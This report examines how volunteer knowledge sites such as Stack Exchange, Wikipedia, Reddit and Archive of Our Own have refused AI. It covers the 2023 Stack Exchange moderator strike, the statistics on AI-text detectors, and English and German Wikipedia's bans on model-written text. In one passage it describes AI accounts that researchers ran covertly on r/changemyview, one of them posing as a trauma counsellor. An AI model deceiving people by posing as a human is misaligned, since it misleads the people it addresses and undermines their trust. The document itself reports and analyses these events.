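# Volunteer knowledge communities that refuse AI: consent, legitimacy and whose preferences count

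## How volunteer knowledge sites are run, and where AI entered them

Volunteer knowledge sites are websites whose text unpaid people write, check and organise. Wikipedia is the largest. Others include the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, many of the discussion forums on Reddit, and Archive of Our Own, a library of fan fiction (stories that fans write about existing books, films and shows). Companies and charities pay for the servers, but their staff write very little of the text. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, volunteers had to decide what to do about programs that could produce a passable paragraph in seconds and were built partly from the volunteers' own work. Many opposed them, banning machine-written text, stopping work in protest at company policy, and objecting to AI companies copying their writing.

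A site's host is the company or charity that owns its servers and name. Contributors write, edit or answer questions without pay, and some are also moderators, with extra powers to remove content or suspend accounts. Readers, who far outnumber everyone else, use the content without adding to it. In this report, a refusal is a community's decision or organised action to keep AI out of some part of its work. Whether a refusal succeeds depends a good deal on how the site divides power among these groups.

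### Who owns, who writes and who decides

The Wikimedia Foundation, an American charity funded mostly by readers' donations, has hosted Wikipedia since 2003. It runs the servers, employs engineers and controls the software. Wikipedia's contributors, called editors, write the articles and the rules for them, and settle disagreements by consensus. For a large question, someone opens a "request for comment", a public discussion that normally runs for 30 days. If the outcome is not obvious, an editor who took no part declares a result, weighing the strength of the arguments first and the number of people on each side second. The English edition has about 800 moderators, called administrators, who can delete pages and block accounts. Neither they nor the co-founder, Jimmy Wales, have more say than other editors over what an article should contain. When Wales publicly criticised an article in November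 2025, one editor replied that Wales was "just an editor" (Wilmot 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*).

Each of Wikipedia's 348 active language editions has its own rules, so a ban on English Wikipedia does not apply to the German or Swahili edition. Many editions began with translations of the English rules and have since changed them. The national charities that support Wikipedia also stay out of rule-making. Wikimedia Australia, for example, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it neither develops nor enforces editorial policy.

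Volunteers have much less control over the Foundation itself. Twelve trustees govern it. Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) explain in *The election that isn't*, an article in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run, that the board picks five trustees for their expertise, reserves one seat for Wales and fills the other six after a community vote. People call these votes elections, but officially they are recommendations that the board may decline. The bylaws guaranteed community voting until December 2020, when the board replaced it with a vaguer "nomination process". In October 2025 the board took two candidates off the ballot days before voting began. In July 2026 it proposed requiring candidates to have at least two years' recent experience in certain offices, such as a seat on an arbitration committee (the elected editors who rule on serious disputes) or on the board of a sizeable organisation.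 Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* that, under this draft, a contributor who has held no such office could not stand.

So editors control the text, while the Foundation controls the software that displays it. A tool that puts a machine-made summary at the top of an article could fall under either's control, because it is software that adds text.

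Stack Exchange belongs to Stack Exchange Inc., which the technology investor Prosus bought in 2021. The network has 173 sites, the best known being Stack Overflow, for programmers, and draws over 100 million visitors a month, according to Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*. Each site has its own rules within a network-wide code of conduct. The network's distinctive feature is that contributors gain powers through reputation. Users vote on each other's questions and answers, and the votes add up to a score that unlocks tools as it rises. On an established site, a person with 2,000 points can edit other people's posts without review, and a person with 3,000 can vote on closing a question. Contributors also elect a small number of moderators to handle cases that this system cannot. Company employees called community managers carry messages between volunteers and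 management.

Wu and colleagues use a distinction from earlier research between revising the rules of day-to-day work and governing how rules are made, including who takes part. For a commercial site, Stack Exchange gave contributors considerable power over daily rules, but no formal process obliged the company to include them when it changed the larger ones. Wu and colleagues interviewed 14 people and analysed 2,070 messages, and found that the lack of such a process was a central grievance in the 2023 strike by moderators and contributors.

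Reddit, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange since March 2024, hosts a vast number of forums called subreddits. Whoever starts a subreddit becomes its first moderator and chooses the others. A few subreddits elect moderators, but usually existing moderators or company staff appoint them, and staff can remove them. Within those limits, moderators can write strict local rules and enforce them as they see fit. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that moderators' work was worth at least $3.4 million in 2020, based on the median hourly wage for comparable services.

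The word "knowledge" fits Archive of Our Own less well, because its contributors don't build a shared work or edit each other's stories. A charity, the Organization for Transformative Works, hosts the archive, and volunteers do nearly all the work of running it. Anyone who donates ten dollars or more can become a member and vote for the charity's board, but writing for the archive doesn't earn a vote. Authors keep ownership of their stories and give the archive permission to store and display them. They can delete a work at any time, or leave it up and detach their name from it.

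Wikipedia and Stack Exchange contributors keep the copyright in what they write but publish it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Reddit users also keep ownership of their posts, but they give the company a broad licence to use them, and the company sells AI developers access to the posts.

Much of the later argument depends on whether volunteers have, or ought to have, a *binding say*, meaning a power over decisions that the host cannot set aside at will, rather than just a chance to comment. The donors who elect the Archive's board have a binding say. Wikipedia's editors have one in practice over articles, but not over the Foundation. Volunteers on Stack Exchange and Reddit use wide powers every day, but the companies that run the sites can change those powers.

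### How language models use the sites

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. To train one, a developer collects an enormous body of writing and has the model predict each next piece from the pieces before it, by giving a probability to every possible piece. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text.

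Volunteer sites make very good training data because they cover almost every subject and people have already removed the rubbish. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* that such communities supplied early training data for today's models. For example, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it went through English Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of its general collection of web pages. It also assembled a separate, better set of pages from links that Reddit users had posted and voted up without knowing that their votes would help select training data.

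This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. It penalises improbable text, and a false sentence that closely resembles true ones is not improbable. For example, a model trained on millions of journal references can combine surnames, a year, a title and page numbers into a convincing reference to an article that nobody wrote. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. Developers reduce them in later training, which includes *preference learning*, where people judge which of two answers is better and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. This helps, but judges who cannot check a claim may reward a confident tone.

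Newer models make things up less often, partly because many of them can search the web before answering. Wales acknowledged this in June 2026 but still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He was giving his own judgement, not a measured rate. Even a low rate is a problem for an encyclopedia, because an invented source looks like a real one until somebody tries to find it.

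Models can also use the sites through search. A chatbot may draw on a Wikipedia article from its training data or fetch the current version when someone asks a question, and in both cases the reader may never visit Wikipedia. Alex Lum, an Australian who has edited Wikipedia for more than 20 years, described to Information Age a feedback loop that can spread errors: a model generates a false claim, an editor pastes it into an article, a program collects the article for an AI company, and another model repeats the claim, now with Wikipedia as its source.

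### Four things that communities have refused

"Refusing AI" can mean at least four different things, and people who agree about one of them often disagree about another.

The most familiar is *AI-written text*, which a model produces and a person or program posts. The moderators of r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where knowledgeable volunteers answer questions about the past, have banned it. English Wikipedia's editors have banned it from articles, with narrow exceptions. Volunteers can enforce these bans themselves because they can already delete posts, but AI-written text is hard to recognise. Lum noted that people treat long dashes as a sign of machine writing, even though Wikipedia's house style calls for them.

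An *AI feature* is a tool that the host builds into the site. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation proposed a two-week test of "simple summaries" of existing articles. A model would write the summaries, editors would moderate them, and a tenth of readers could choose to open them. Editors objected in large numbers and the Foundation paused the plan. Because the machine-written text would have come from the site's own tool rather than from editors' contributions, editors could not have removed the feature by editing an article. Only the Foundation, as host, could switch it off, so the objectors had to persuade the Foundation.

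*Reuse for AI* means copying a site's content to train a model or to supply its answers, and it happens mostly off the site. Stack Overflow users protested in 2024 when the company announced a partnership with OpenAI that covered their posts. Some contributors object to the copying itself, some to the loss of credit, and some to the host being paid when the writers are not. Others object to restrictions on access. Wu and colleagues found Stack Exchange contributors angry that the company had stopped publishing its regular free download of the site's content, which they regarded as a promise to the public. Hosts also object to the cost of AI companies' use of their servers. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026), Wales urged AI companies to "pay their fair share" because their millions of requests to Wikipedia's servers cost money. A company could meet that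 complaint by paying its share of the server bill, without asking contributors for consent.

*AI accounts* are programs that take part in a site as members and sometimes pose as people. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran such accounts on the subreddit r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and posted more than a thousand comments there between late 2024 and early 2025. They told nobody until the experiment was over. One of the accounts claimed to be a trauma counsellor. The moderators' complaint would have stood even if every comment had been accurate and kind, because members had come to argue with people. Keeping such accounts out is hard and getting harder. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, start from the difficulty of telling humans from machines online and point out that ways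 of proving one is human compete with privacy and free speech. Many Wikipedia editors, for instance, work under pseudonyms and would not want to prove their identity with a passport.

Because these are separate things, a community can refuse one and welcome another without contradicting itself. Wikipedia's policy, for example, bars editors from generating articles with a language model but lets them use one for basic copyedits to their own writing and, under further conditions, for translations from another language edition. Editors have long approved automated accounts, or bots, for particular chores, provided that the operator asks first. They also rely on AI tools that detect suspected vandalism and alert human administrators, who judge the edits themselves. Lum told Information Age that editors were "certainly not against AI". A fan fiction author might not much mind a stranger posting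 a machine-written story, but mind very much that a company trained a model on hers.

Nearly everyone in these disputes accepts that volunteers did the work and that hosts own the servers, but they disagree about what follows from that. One question is whether writing for free earns people a binding say, or whether a host must put readers first, most of whom have never edited a page. Another is whether someone who posted an answer in 2012, under a licence that allowed almost any use, consented to its use in training a kind of machine that few people then imagined. It is also unclear whom the objectors speak for, since the people who join policy discussions are always a small fraction of contributors and a tiny fraction of readers. These are questions of legitimacy, the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. There are also practical disagreements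 about what refusal protects, what people who only came with a question lose by it, and whether it can last on servers that someone else owns. A developer who wanted a model to respect a community's wishes, and not just the pooled preferences of paid raters, would first have to work out whose wishes count as the community's.

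## The view that those who do the work should have a binding say

Many volunteers believe the people who write and check a site's content should have a binding say over its rules. They argued for this on Stack Exchange in the summer of 2023, when moderators went on strike over an instruction about AI-written answers. The company at first kept the full instruction secret but later published it.

### The ban and the company's reversal

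Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT less than a week after its release. *Temporary policy* (2022) described the ban as a way to slow the influx of ChatGPT answers until the moderators had settled a final policy with the company and other users. Their main reason, which the programmer Simon Willison (2022) quoted on his blog, was that the answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and people without the expertise to check them were posting thousands of them. Someone who knew the subject then had to read each one closely to find out that it was bad.

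Volunteers could not keep up with that, so the moderators decided to deal with the people who posted such answers as well as the posts. They would suspend anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the ban, even for a post that would otherwise have been acceptable. The ban in Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) covers all generative AI and is no longer called temporary.

At first the company helped by publishing a help page about the ban and letting Stack Overflow's moderators go straight to a 30-day suspension. Other sites on the network wrote their own rules, and on at least one site a suspension could last a year.

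On 29 May 2023 the company changed course and told moderators in a private message to stop relying on GPT detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and "to stop suspending due to AI-generated content in general". Under the full message, which Stack Exchange (2023) released two months later, moderators could accept only one kind of evidence of AI use, a voluntary admission by the author. They could count an obvious leftover from pasting, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, as an admission, but they could not try to elicit one. They had to reject reports based on a detector or intuition. They could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting bad answers if they gave poor quality as the reason.

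The next day the company posted a shorter, milder version for everyone else. It said moderators had been asked to apply "a very strict standard of evidence", which guesses from writing style did not meet. It did not mention that only an admission would meet that standard. Moderators knew the difference but could not publish the private text, so they seemed to ordinary users to be overreacting to a reasonable request for care. One contributor later wrote that the episode looked like a deliberate set-up.

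The company said it doesn't normally publish enforcement guidelines because they can help people get round the rules. At least one user agreed, saying the full text would have given a free pass to anyone who wanted to game the system. That may well be right, but the secrecy also kept most of the people who had voted for local bans from discussing what had happened to them.

The bans were technically still in force. One contributor, who had seen the private text and opposed it, asked colleagues to stop saying that the company had allowed AI-written answers, since it had only made the rule against them nearly impossible to enforce. Others replied that this made no practical difference if nobody was allowed to enforce the rule.

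### The company's evidence

The company thought that moderators were punishing innocent people, and it had some evidence. It had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly attributed 32% of them to GPT, give or take six points. Accepting a positive result from either of two detectors raised the error rate to around 50%. Requiring both to agree lowered it to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

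These figures are consistent. If two detectors err independently, the chance that at least one flags a human post is 1 − 0.68², or 54%, and the chance that both do is 0.32², or 10%. But the company then wrote that half of the posts flagged under the "either detector" approach could be human, which doesn't follow, because the 50% is the share of human posts that get flagged. The share of flagged posts that are human depends on how many posts were machine-written.

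For example, suppose a moderator runs one detector on 1,000 posts, 100 of them written by ChatGPT, and it catches 90 of those. It will also flag 288 of the 900 human posts, so about three-quarters of the posts it flags will be human-written. If the moderator instead tests only posts that already look suspicious, and ChatGPT wrote half of those, about a quarter of the flagged posts will be human-written. Neither result would justify a suspension on its own. But the harm depends a great deal on what the moderator does before and after using the detector, and the company had not asked moderators about that.

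The company was also worried about discrimination. It cited research in which detectors misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers 45 to 80% of the time. Since it doesn't record users' native languages, it compared countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for GPT use as their share of participation would imply, compared with 2.7 times in Bangladesh, 1.75 times in India and 0.6 times in the United States. The company said it did not think any moderator was consciously biased, and blamed the tools.

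Its last argument, in the public version, was that excessive suspensions might be driving away many legitimate contributors. A few days later Stack Exchange published more data and reported that the rate of GPT posts had fallen steadily since ChatGPT's release and was now very small, while suspensions of frequent answerers had risen. The site saves drafts as people type, so staff could look for long answers that had appeared all at once. Such answers became much more common after ChatGPT's release but were back to their old level by around the start of May. Suspensions had not fallen nearly as fast, and when suspended users appealed, staff were unable to confirm the reason for the suspension more often than usual.

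This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the company made it sound. The method detects pasting, and some people paste in answers they wrote themselves in another program. The ban might also have caused the fall, which would be a reason to keep it.

### How the moderators answered

Moderators mainly replied that the company had misunderstood how they worked. In the discussion under Stack Exchange's text, a moderator of nearly ten years explained that users often ran a detector to confirm a hunch before reporting a post, but moderators decided on other grounds, such as how fast somebody was posting and whether the style fitted. For example, a person who had written two halting answers a year would attract attention by posting several long ones in perfect English within an hour. Others looked for invented facts, contradictions and answers that missed the point of the question. Another participant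 said it had been clear on Stack Overflow since about the second week that detectors were unreliable.

The company had anticipated this and argued that people's instincts were no better than the detectors, because people had trained them on the detectors' output. Several contributors, including one who had never learned the name of a detector, said this was false.

They also criticized the statistics. Detectors usually return a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a post counts as machine-written. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, so an error rate means little unless the threshold is known. Moderators inferred that the company had used 50%, which would treat a post that scored 51% the same as one that scored 99%.

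The differences between countries may exist simply because people in some places used ChatGPT more. One contributor pointed to the company's 2023 survey of developers, in which 83.6% of respondents in India used AI tools or planned to, more than in any other country listed. That is weak support for the explanation, since using an AI tool at work is different from pasting its answers into a website. A moderator who later helped to negotiate the settlement took the charge of bias more seriously, and wrote that only the company could investigate it, because only it could match large numbers of users to places.

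Another moderator said that staff had been unable to point to a single confirmed wrongful suspension. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because wrongful suspensions can seldom be confirmed: a person who wrote an answer unaided cannot prove it, and a person who used ChatGPT can deny it. Neither side knew how often moderators were right. The company had measured the accuracy of tools that moderators said they did not rely on. Nobody had tested the moderators' own ability to recognize AI-written answers, though they were confident in it.

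In that position, the company could reasonably ask moderators to be more cautious. Accepting only an admission as evidence was harder to justify, because hardly anyone who breaks a rule on purpose admits it. Moderators deal with spam and vote-rigging partly by checking hunches, and the company had never required a confession in those cases.

### The strike

Moderators began organising on 1 June in a private channel on the chat service Discord. Wu and colleagues describe a tiered structure in which a small group planned in private, then published an open letter on its own website, opened a public Discord server and posted regular updates on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing policy. The moderators had already chosen their tactics by the time many contributors heard of the dispute.

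The letter appeared on 5 June. Its signatories objected that they could no longer remove answers for being AI-written, which they said would fill the sites with errors and plagiarism. They also objected that the company had overridden decisions that each community had always made for itself. They said they would stop moderating until the company withdrew the policy.

Over 120 of the network's roughly 540 serving moderators signed, which is under a quarter, along with hundreds of contributors and several former employees. Someone soon started a thread called *Why has only a minority of SE moderators indicated their support* (2023). But the number of signatures is a poor measure of the pressure on the company. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that most sites could manage for five days without moderators, but that Stack Overflow's queues of reported posts would fill up immediately.

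Contributors who joined stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, their own program for finding spam across the network. Spammers advertising pirated video streams had been attacking Server Fault, the site for system administrators, since February. Most readers had never noticed because SmokeDetector usually got rid of the posts within five minutes, but they would see the spam now that the program was off.

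Some people who sympathised with the strikers thought the strike was a mistake. On the network's site for Unix and Linux users, a contributor urged moderators to wait and let the policy fail in public, arguing that the company was right to worry about false accusations and racial bias, and that ordinary users would suffer most from a strike. A striking moderator replied that the company could have had a pause in suspensions just by asking. The moderators were angry because they had been ordered to act against the decisions of their own communities.

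The company kept notices of the strike out of the spots where Stack Exchange sites feature important posts, but it also asked to negotiate. According to a moderator writing in *Why has only a minority of SE moderators indicated their support*, weeks of argument through the usual channels had achieved nothing, and the company asked only after the strike had started and reached the press. The strikers elected three representatives, who negotiated for several weeks with three from the company.

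*Reshaping platform governmentality* (2026), a study by Renard and colleagues, examines this use of the company's own system against it. "Governmentality" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways an authority shapes how people conduct themselves. The study finds two of his types of power on Stack Exchange: discipline, which trains and corrects individuals, and security, which manages a population through its overall patterns. It argues that people can also use the mechanisms that support this power to resist it. Moderators repurposed features of the site, mobilised users and bargained for more autonomy. Many, for instance, added "on strike" to their display names, so that every comment they made on company policy also advertised the strike.

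### Why they struck

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI triggered the strike but that its cause was older, though the letter alone suggests the strike was about AI. They analysed messages from 15 heavily discussed threads on Meta Stack Exchange, dating from June 2023 to September 2024, and interviewed current and former users, moderators and employees. When they sorted this material into themes, the one that kept recurring was that the company had once treated contributors as partners and now made decisions without them.

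People kept bringing up the events of autumn 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica Cellio, without warning. Her removal followed a discussion in the moderators' private chat about a coming change to the code of conduct. Several other moderators resigned in protest. The title of one thread, *Firing mods and forced relicensing* (2019), linked her removal to a second grievance, the company's decision to change the licence on existing posts. More than three years later, some signatories of the strike letter still had her name in their usernames.

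The company tried to repair the damage with a written agreement, which it announced in July 2020 after eight months of drafting and a review in which moderators posted more than 35 responses (Stack Exchange, 2020). On a help page, it promised to show any new policy to a council of moderators first, revise it after feedback, take it to all moderators and then publish it. By May 2023 the council no longer existed. Staff took the new rule straight to the moderators as an order and published only a description of it. To people who remembered 2019, the company was repeating behaviour it had since promised in writing to avoid.

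Wu and colleagues' interviewees also had smaller complaints. The company had proposed letting people vote without earning any reputation, which would have weakened the system that moves the best answers to the top. It had neglected moderators' tools as the network grew. A former community manager had become so unsure of what was confidential that they stopped talking to users. Another interviewee, who had moderated for years, thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. Interviewees also brought up the dispute over the free download of the site's content.

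Most of this evidence comes from people who were likely to hold that view. Nearly all the interviewees had at least five years on the site, and the researchers recruited partly through a Discord server that dated from the strike. The interviews also took place more than a year after the strike, when people had had time to settle on a story. But the public posts from June 2023 support the same account, since strikers wrote then that they were not acting out of a general hatred of AI. The evidence is good on what strikers thought they were doing, but it can't establish that a better-liked company could have given the same order without trouble. An instruction that stopped moderators from enforcing a popular ban might have caused trouble anywhere.

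### What the agreement gave them

The negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August, and the strike ended on 7 August. The strikers got most of what they wanted on AI-written text. Stack Exchange adopted an interim policy that lets moderators act on one strong sign that a model wrote a post, or on several weak ones. A strong sign is one that almost never occurs in human writing, such as an opening that introduces the answer's author as a large language model. Moderators do not have to file their reasons each time, but they must be able to tell staff which signs they relied on if asked. The company does not accept some kinds of evidence at all. A working group of moderators, staff and experienced users was to test further signs and draw up a permanent policy.

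One moderator found this much the same as before, apart from the length of suspensions. A less satisfied user asked why moderators needed special rules for AI when the company trusted them to deal with spam. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice-president for community, announced the policy. He called the previous one "obviously flawed" and apologised to moderators who had taken it as an accusation of racism. The negotiators had recommended an apology but not made it a condition.

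The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request. The strike was partly about a secret policy, but everyone can now read the rule and argue about it, and only the methods of detection are hidden, as they are for vote-rigging. This secrecy does leave a suspended newcomer with less information than a moderator has. The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they paste text into the answer box, because many who broke it seemed not to know about it.

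The other terms were about how the company makes rules. Under Stack Exchange's *Moderator Agreement*, it must post any network-wide policy for moderators at least seven business days before adopting it, so they can comment. It may not talk to the press about moderation without a community manager's approval. Staff can also no longer require moderators to act against other users based only on a private instruction.

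The settlement's review period requires only consultation. The company has to wait seven business days and read what moderators write, and it can then do what it had planned. Wu and colleagues see the settlement as giving the community a more binding role, which is a generous description of the review period. Still, consultation would have had some value in May 2023, when moderators could have explained within a day that they did not depend on detectors.

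Moderators come closer to a binding say through a procedure for ruling that the company has broken the agreement. As Stack Exchange described it, 15 moderators must sign a petition. The company then has seven business days to admit the violation or explain why it disagrees. If it disagrees, moderators vote for ten business days. If at least 20% of active moderators take part and at least 90% of those voting find a violation, the company must undo what it did and apologise in public.

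On a network with 540 active moderators, at least 108 would have to vote, and if only 108 did, 11 dissenters would be enough to clear the company. The roughly 120 moderators who signed the strike letter could have won such a vote only if no more than 13 others opposed them. Critics complained that these thresholds favoured the company in all but the most blatant cases. The company also kept the right to decide whether the process had been "fairly completed".

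It is also unclear how firmly the agreement binds the company. When a critic called the procedure a gentleman's agreement, one moderator replied that it was a legally binding contract. A former employee had taken a different view in *Questions about the new minimum age for diamond moderators* (2020), a thread about an earlier change. He compared the agreement to a click-through software licence, because the company could change the terms at any time and a moderator who disliked them could only leave. In Stack Exchange's *Moderation strike* (2023), Beaudette promised the company's "best efforts" to keep to the letter and spirit of the settlement. This reassured some users, but others wanted to hear it from the chief executive, who had said nothing.

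### The argument, and the owner's objection

The strikers never set out their case as a formal argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Volunteers write the answers and sort the good ones from the bad, and without that work the site is worth very little.
2. A rule about which answers are acceptable determines how much sorting there is to do and whether it can succeed, so volunteers bear most of the cost if the rule is a bad one.
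3. The company attracted volunteers by telling them that the sites were theirs to run, and they gave years of work on that understanding.
4. If people have given years of work on such an understanding, the other side may not override them at will on a matter where they bear the cost.
5. A right to be consulted does not prevent this, because the company can listen and then go ahead anyway.
6. Volunteers should therefore have a binding say over rules about which answers are acceptable.

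The first two premises would not be enough. Someone who volunteers as a museum guide every Saturday does not thereby gain a vote on the museum's opening hours. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and on Stack Exchange there is good evidence for it. The tour that introduces newcomers to each site describes it as "built and run by you", and for more than a decade communities did decide what to accept. Some sites, for example, welcome questions asking for a product recommendation, and others forbid them. One moderator reviewed the company's earlier network-wide policies and found that they dealt with legal duties, serious harm or basic civility, not with what made a good answer.

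The obvious objection is that the company owns the site, pays for the servers and answers to investors. It may therefore change the rules, and volunteers are free to leave. A critic of the strike wrote in *Why has only a minority of SE moderators indicated their support* that no business would want volunteers to threaten it and then ask to "negotiate".

This is mostly right about legal power, and the strikers did not deny it. The moderator who had gone through the earlier policies conceded that the company owned the infrastructure and could do as it liked. The dispute was over how it could justify this order while still telling people that they ran the sites. Owners often limit their own rights. A landlord who has let a flat still owns it but can't walk in whenever he pleases, because he agreed to terms that the tenant relied on. A promise to volunteers may be harder to enforce in court than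 a lease, but breaking it still wrongs them.

Owning the servers also does not entitle the company to anyone's free time. It could forbid moderators to delete a post, but it could not make them spend the evening deleting spam, so in that sense they withheld nothing that belonged to the company when they went on strike.

The objection does succeed against the broader view that unpaid work always earns a binding say. If a company opened a new site and told everyone from the start that staff would make all the rules, it would owe its contributors much less. The argument also doesn't cover every decision on Stack Exchange, where volunteers have a strong claim to decide what counts as an acceptable answer but a much weaker claim to decide on advertising or staff pay.

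Wu and colleagues would go further than the settlement did. They suggest giving a community representative a seat on the company's board and a veto over network-wide moderation policy. That representative could have blocked the May 2023 order. But a veto would not have helped a programmer in Lahore whom a moderator had wrongly suspended, and whose claim to fair treatment is as good as the moderators' claim to be heard. The interim policy handles this better than either side's original position did, because it lets communities keep their bans and lets the company ask a moderator to justify a particular suspension.

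## The view that a community may keep AI-written text out

Stack Exchange's moderators had to strike before they could continue enforcing a rule they had already made. Wikipedia's editors have not had that problem, because the Wikimedia Foundation leaves article content to them. They argued about AI-written text mostly with each other, and English Wikipedia took more than three years to go from its first experiments to a general ban.

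### How English Wikipedia arrived at a ban

Richard Knipel, a longtime Wikipedia editor, used ChatGPT to draft an article called "Artwork title" on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Another editor who tried it thought its overview of "weaponized incompetence" was decent but found that the citations were made up. In 2023 editors drafted a policy on language models. Many thought a ban too harsh because the tools saved some people time, and the discussion deadlocked. The draft is now an essay, Wikipedia's term for a page of non-binding advice.

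Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes two recurring disagreements among editors. Some wanted to enforce the existing rules, which forbid false or unsourced text whoever wrote it, while others wanted to limit mass-produced text as such. The second disagreement was about small uses of AI. Supporters of AI repeatedly warned that a ban would outlaw grammar checks, which Bjork-James considers a straw man, and opponents of AI could not agree on a minimum list of things to forbid.

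The procedure made agreement harder because a request for comment needs something close to consensus. A draft can fail because different people dislike different clauses, even if most of them want some kind of rule. According to a critical essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's editor-run newspaper, Wikimedia projects have added their own thresholds, "formalized or implied", to the usual difficulty of changing an organisation.

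Editors made more progress with narrower measures. In December 2023 some of them founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which looks for AI-written articles and repairs them or gets them deleted. It had over 200 registered volunteers by early 2026 and maintains a guide to the signs of AI writing. A rule also lets editors strike out or collapse discussion comments that a model "obviously generated (not merely refined)".

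In August 2025 the community adopted G15, a speedy deletion rule for AI-written articles. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. Under G15, an administrator can delete a page at once if it contains something that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user ("Here is your article about…"), a reference to a work that doesn't exist, or a nonsensical citation. The rule avoids much of the trouble that Stack Exchange had with detectors, because the evidence is on the page and shows that whoever posted the text hadn't read it properly. But it doesn't cover AI-written articles that the poster has cleaned up, and Ilyas Lebleu, the founder of AI Cleanup, called it a "band-aid".

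On 24 November 2025 Wikipedia editors adopted their first guideline on writing with language models. Under the guideline, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". People could still add machine-written paragraphs to existing articles, and it was unclear whether an article that a model generated from an editor's notes counted as "from scratch". Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

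They started discussing a replacement in December. An editor called Kowal2701 began the draft, and Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, opened a request for comment on it. Kowal2701 later estimated that each of them had written about a third of it and other editors the rest. The new guideline took effect on 20 March 2026. It prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", except to copyedit an editor's own writing or to translate from another language edition.

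Quartz reported the vote as 40 to 2 and others as 44 to 2, while Adair wrote only that more than 40 editors took part. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, but such a small turnout raises the question of whom the result represents. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) compared the vote to the discussions that Wikipedia editors close early because one side has no realistic chance.

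### Why the March text passed

More and more of the complaints that reached administrators were about language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a person quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lebleu had doubted that an earlier guideline would last, because editors were so divided, but by March saw "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

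The drafting probably helped too. Earlier supporters of a ban had tried to list the uses they wanted to forbid but never agreed on them. The March text forbids generating and rewriting in general, then lists the exceptions. These include basic copyediting, so nobody could still object that the rule would outlaw a grammar check. Supporters also said that a clear rule would protect people from unfair accusations, which gave some of the doubters a reason to want one. This explanation is partly a reconstruction from the text and its proposer's later comments, and nobody has surveyed the editors who changed their minds.

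Editors kept adjusting the copyediting exception after it passed. Two days after adoption, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed a model to suggest "refinements" to an editor's own writing. By late April, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits". An editor could plausibly have called a model's rewrite of a clumsy paragraph a refinement, but hardly a basic copyedit. Both versions require a human to review the suggestions and forbid the model from adding content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it.

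The exception for translation is riskier. Editors can use a model to translate an article from another edition, but they have to know the source language well enough to check the result. 404 Media reported that AI translations had swapped sources and added unsourced sentences, and that some had added whole paragraphs that drew on unrelated material. These errors are hard to spot because the article looks like a copy of something people have already checked, and readers of the English version usually can't compare it with the original.

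David Lovett, an editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it was strict enough. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, liked that the rule was simple and clear.

### The German ban

German Wikipedia had already gone further. Its regular contributors voted 208 to 108 for a ban in a ballot that closed on 15 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The ban covers any text that a language model created or edited, in articles and on discussion pages. Some supporters thought that including discussion pages was excessive.

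| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | No generating or rewriting with a model | No text that a model created or edited |
| Corrections | Basic copyedits to one's own writing | Spelling and grammar only |
| Translation from another edition | Allowed, under separate guidance | Allowed if the editor checks all of it |
| Discussion pages | Editors may strike or collapse obviously generated comments | Same ban as for articles |
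| Penalties | None fixed, and style alone cannot justify one | Permanent block for repeat offenders, on very clear evidence |

The German rule also forbids editors to cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. This is likely to cause trouble, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*, because many reputable journals now let authors use a language model if they disclose it. On a strict reading, editors could not cite a sound medical paper if its author had disclosed some AI help with the phrasing. Editors can use AI for research but must evaluate the results themselves. They can use AI-generated images only in exceptional cases, after a discussion, and never in place of a missing photograph of a real person.

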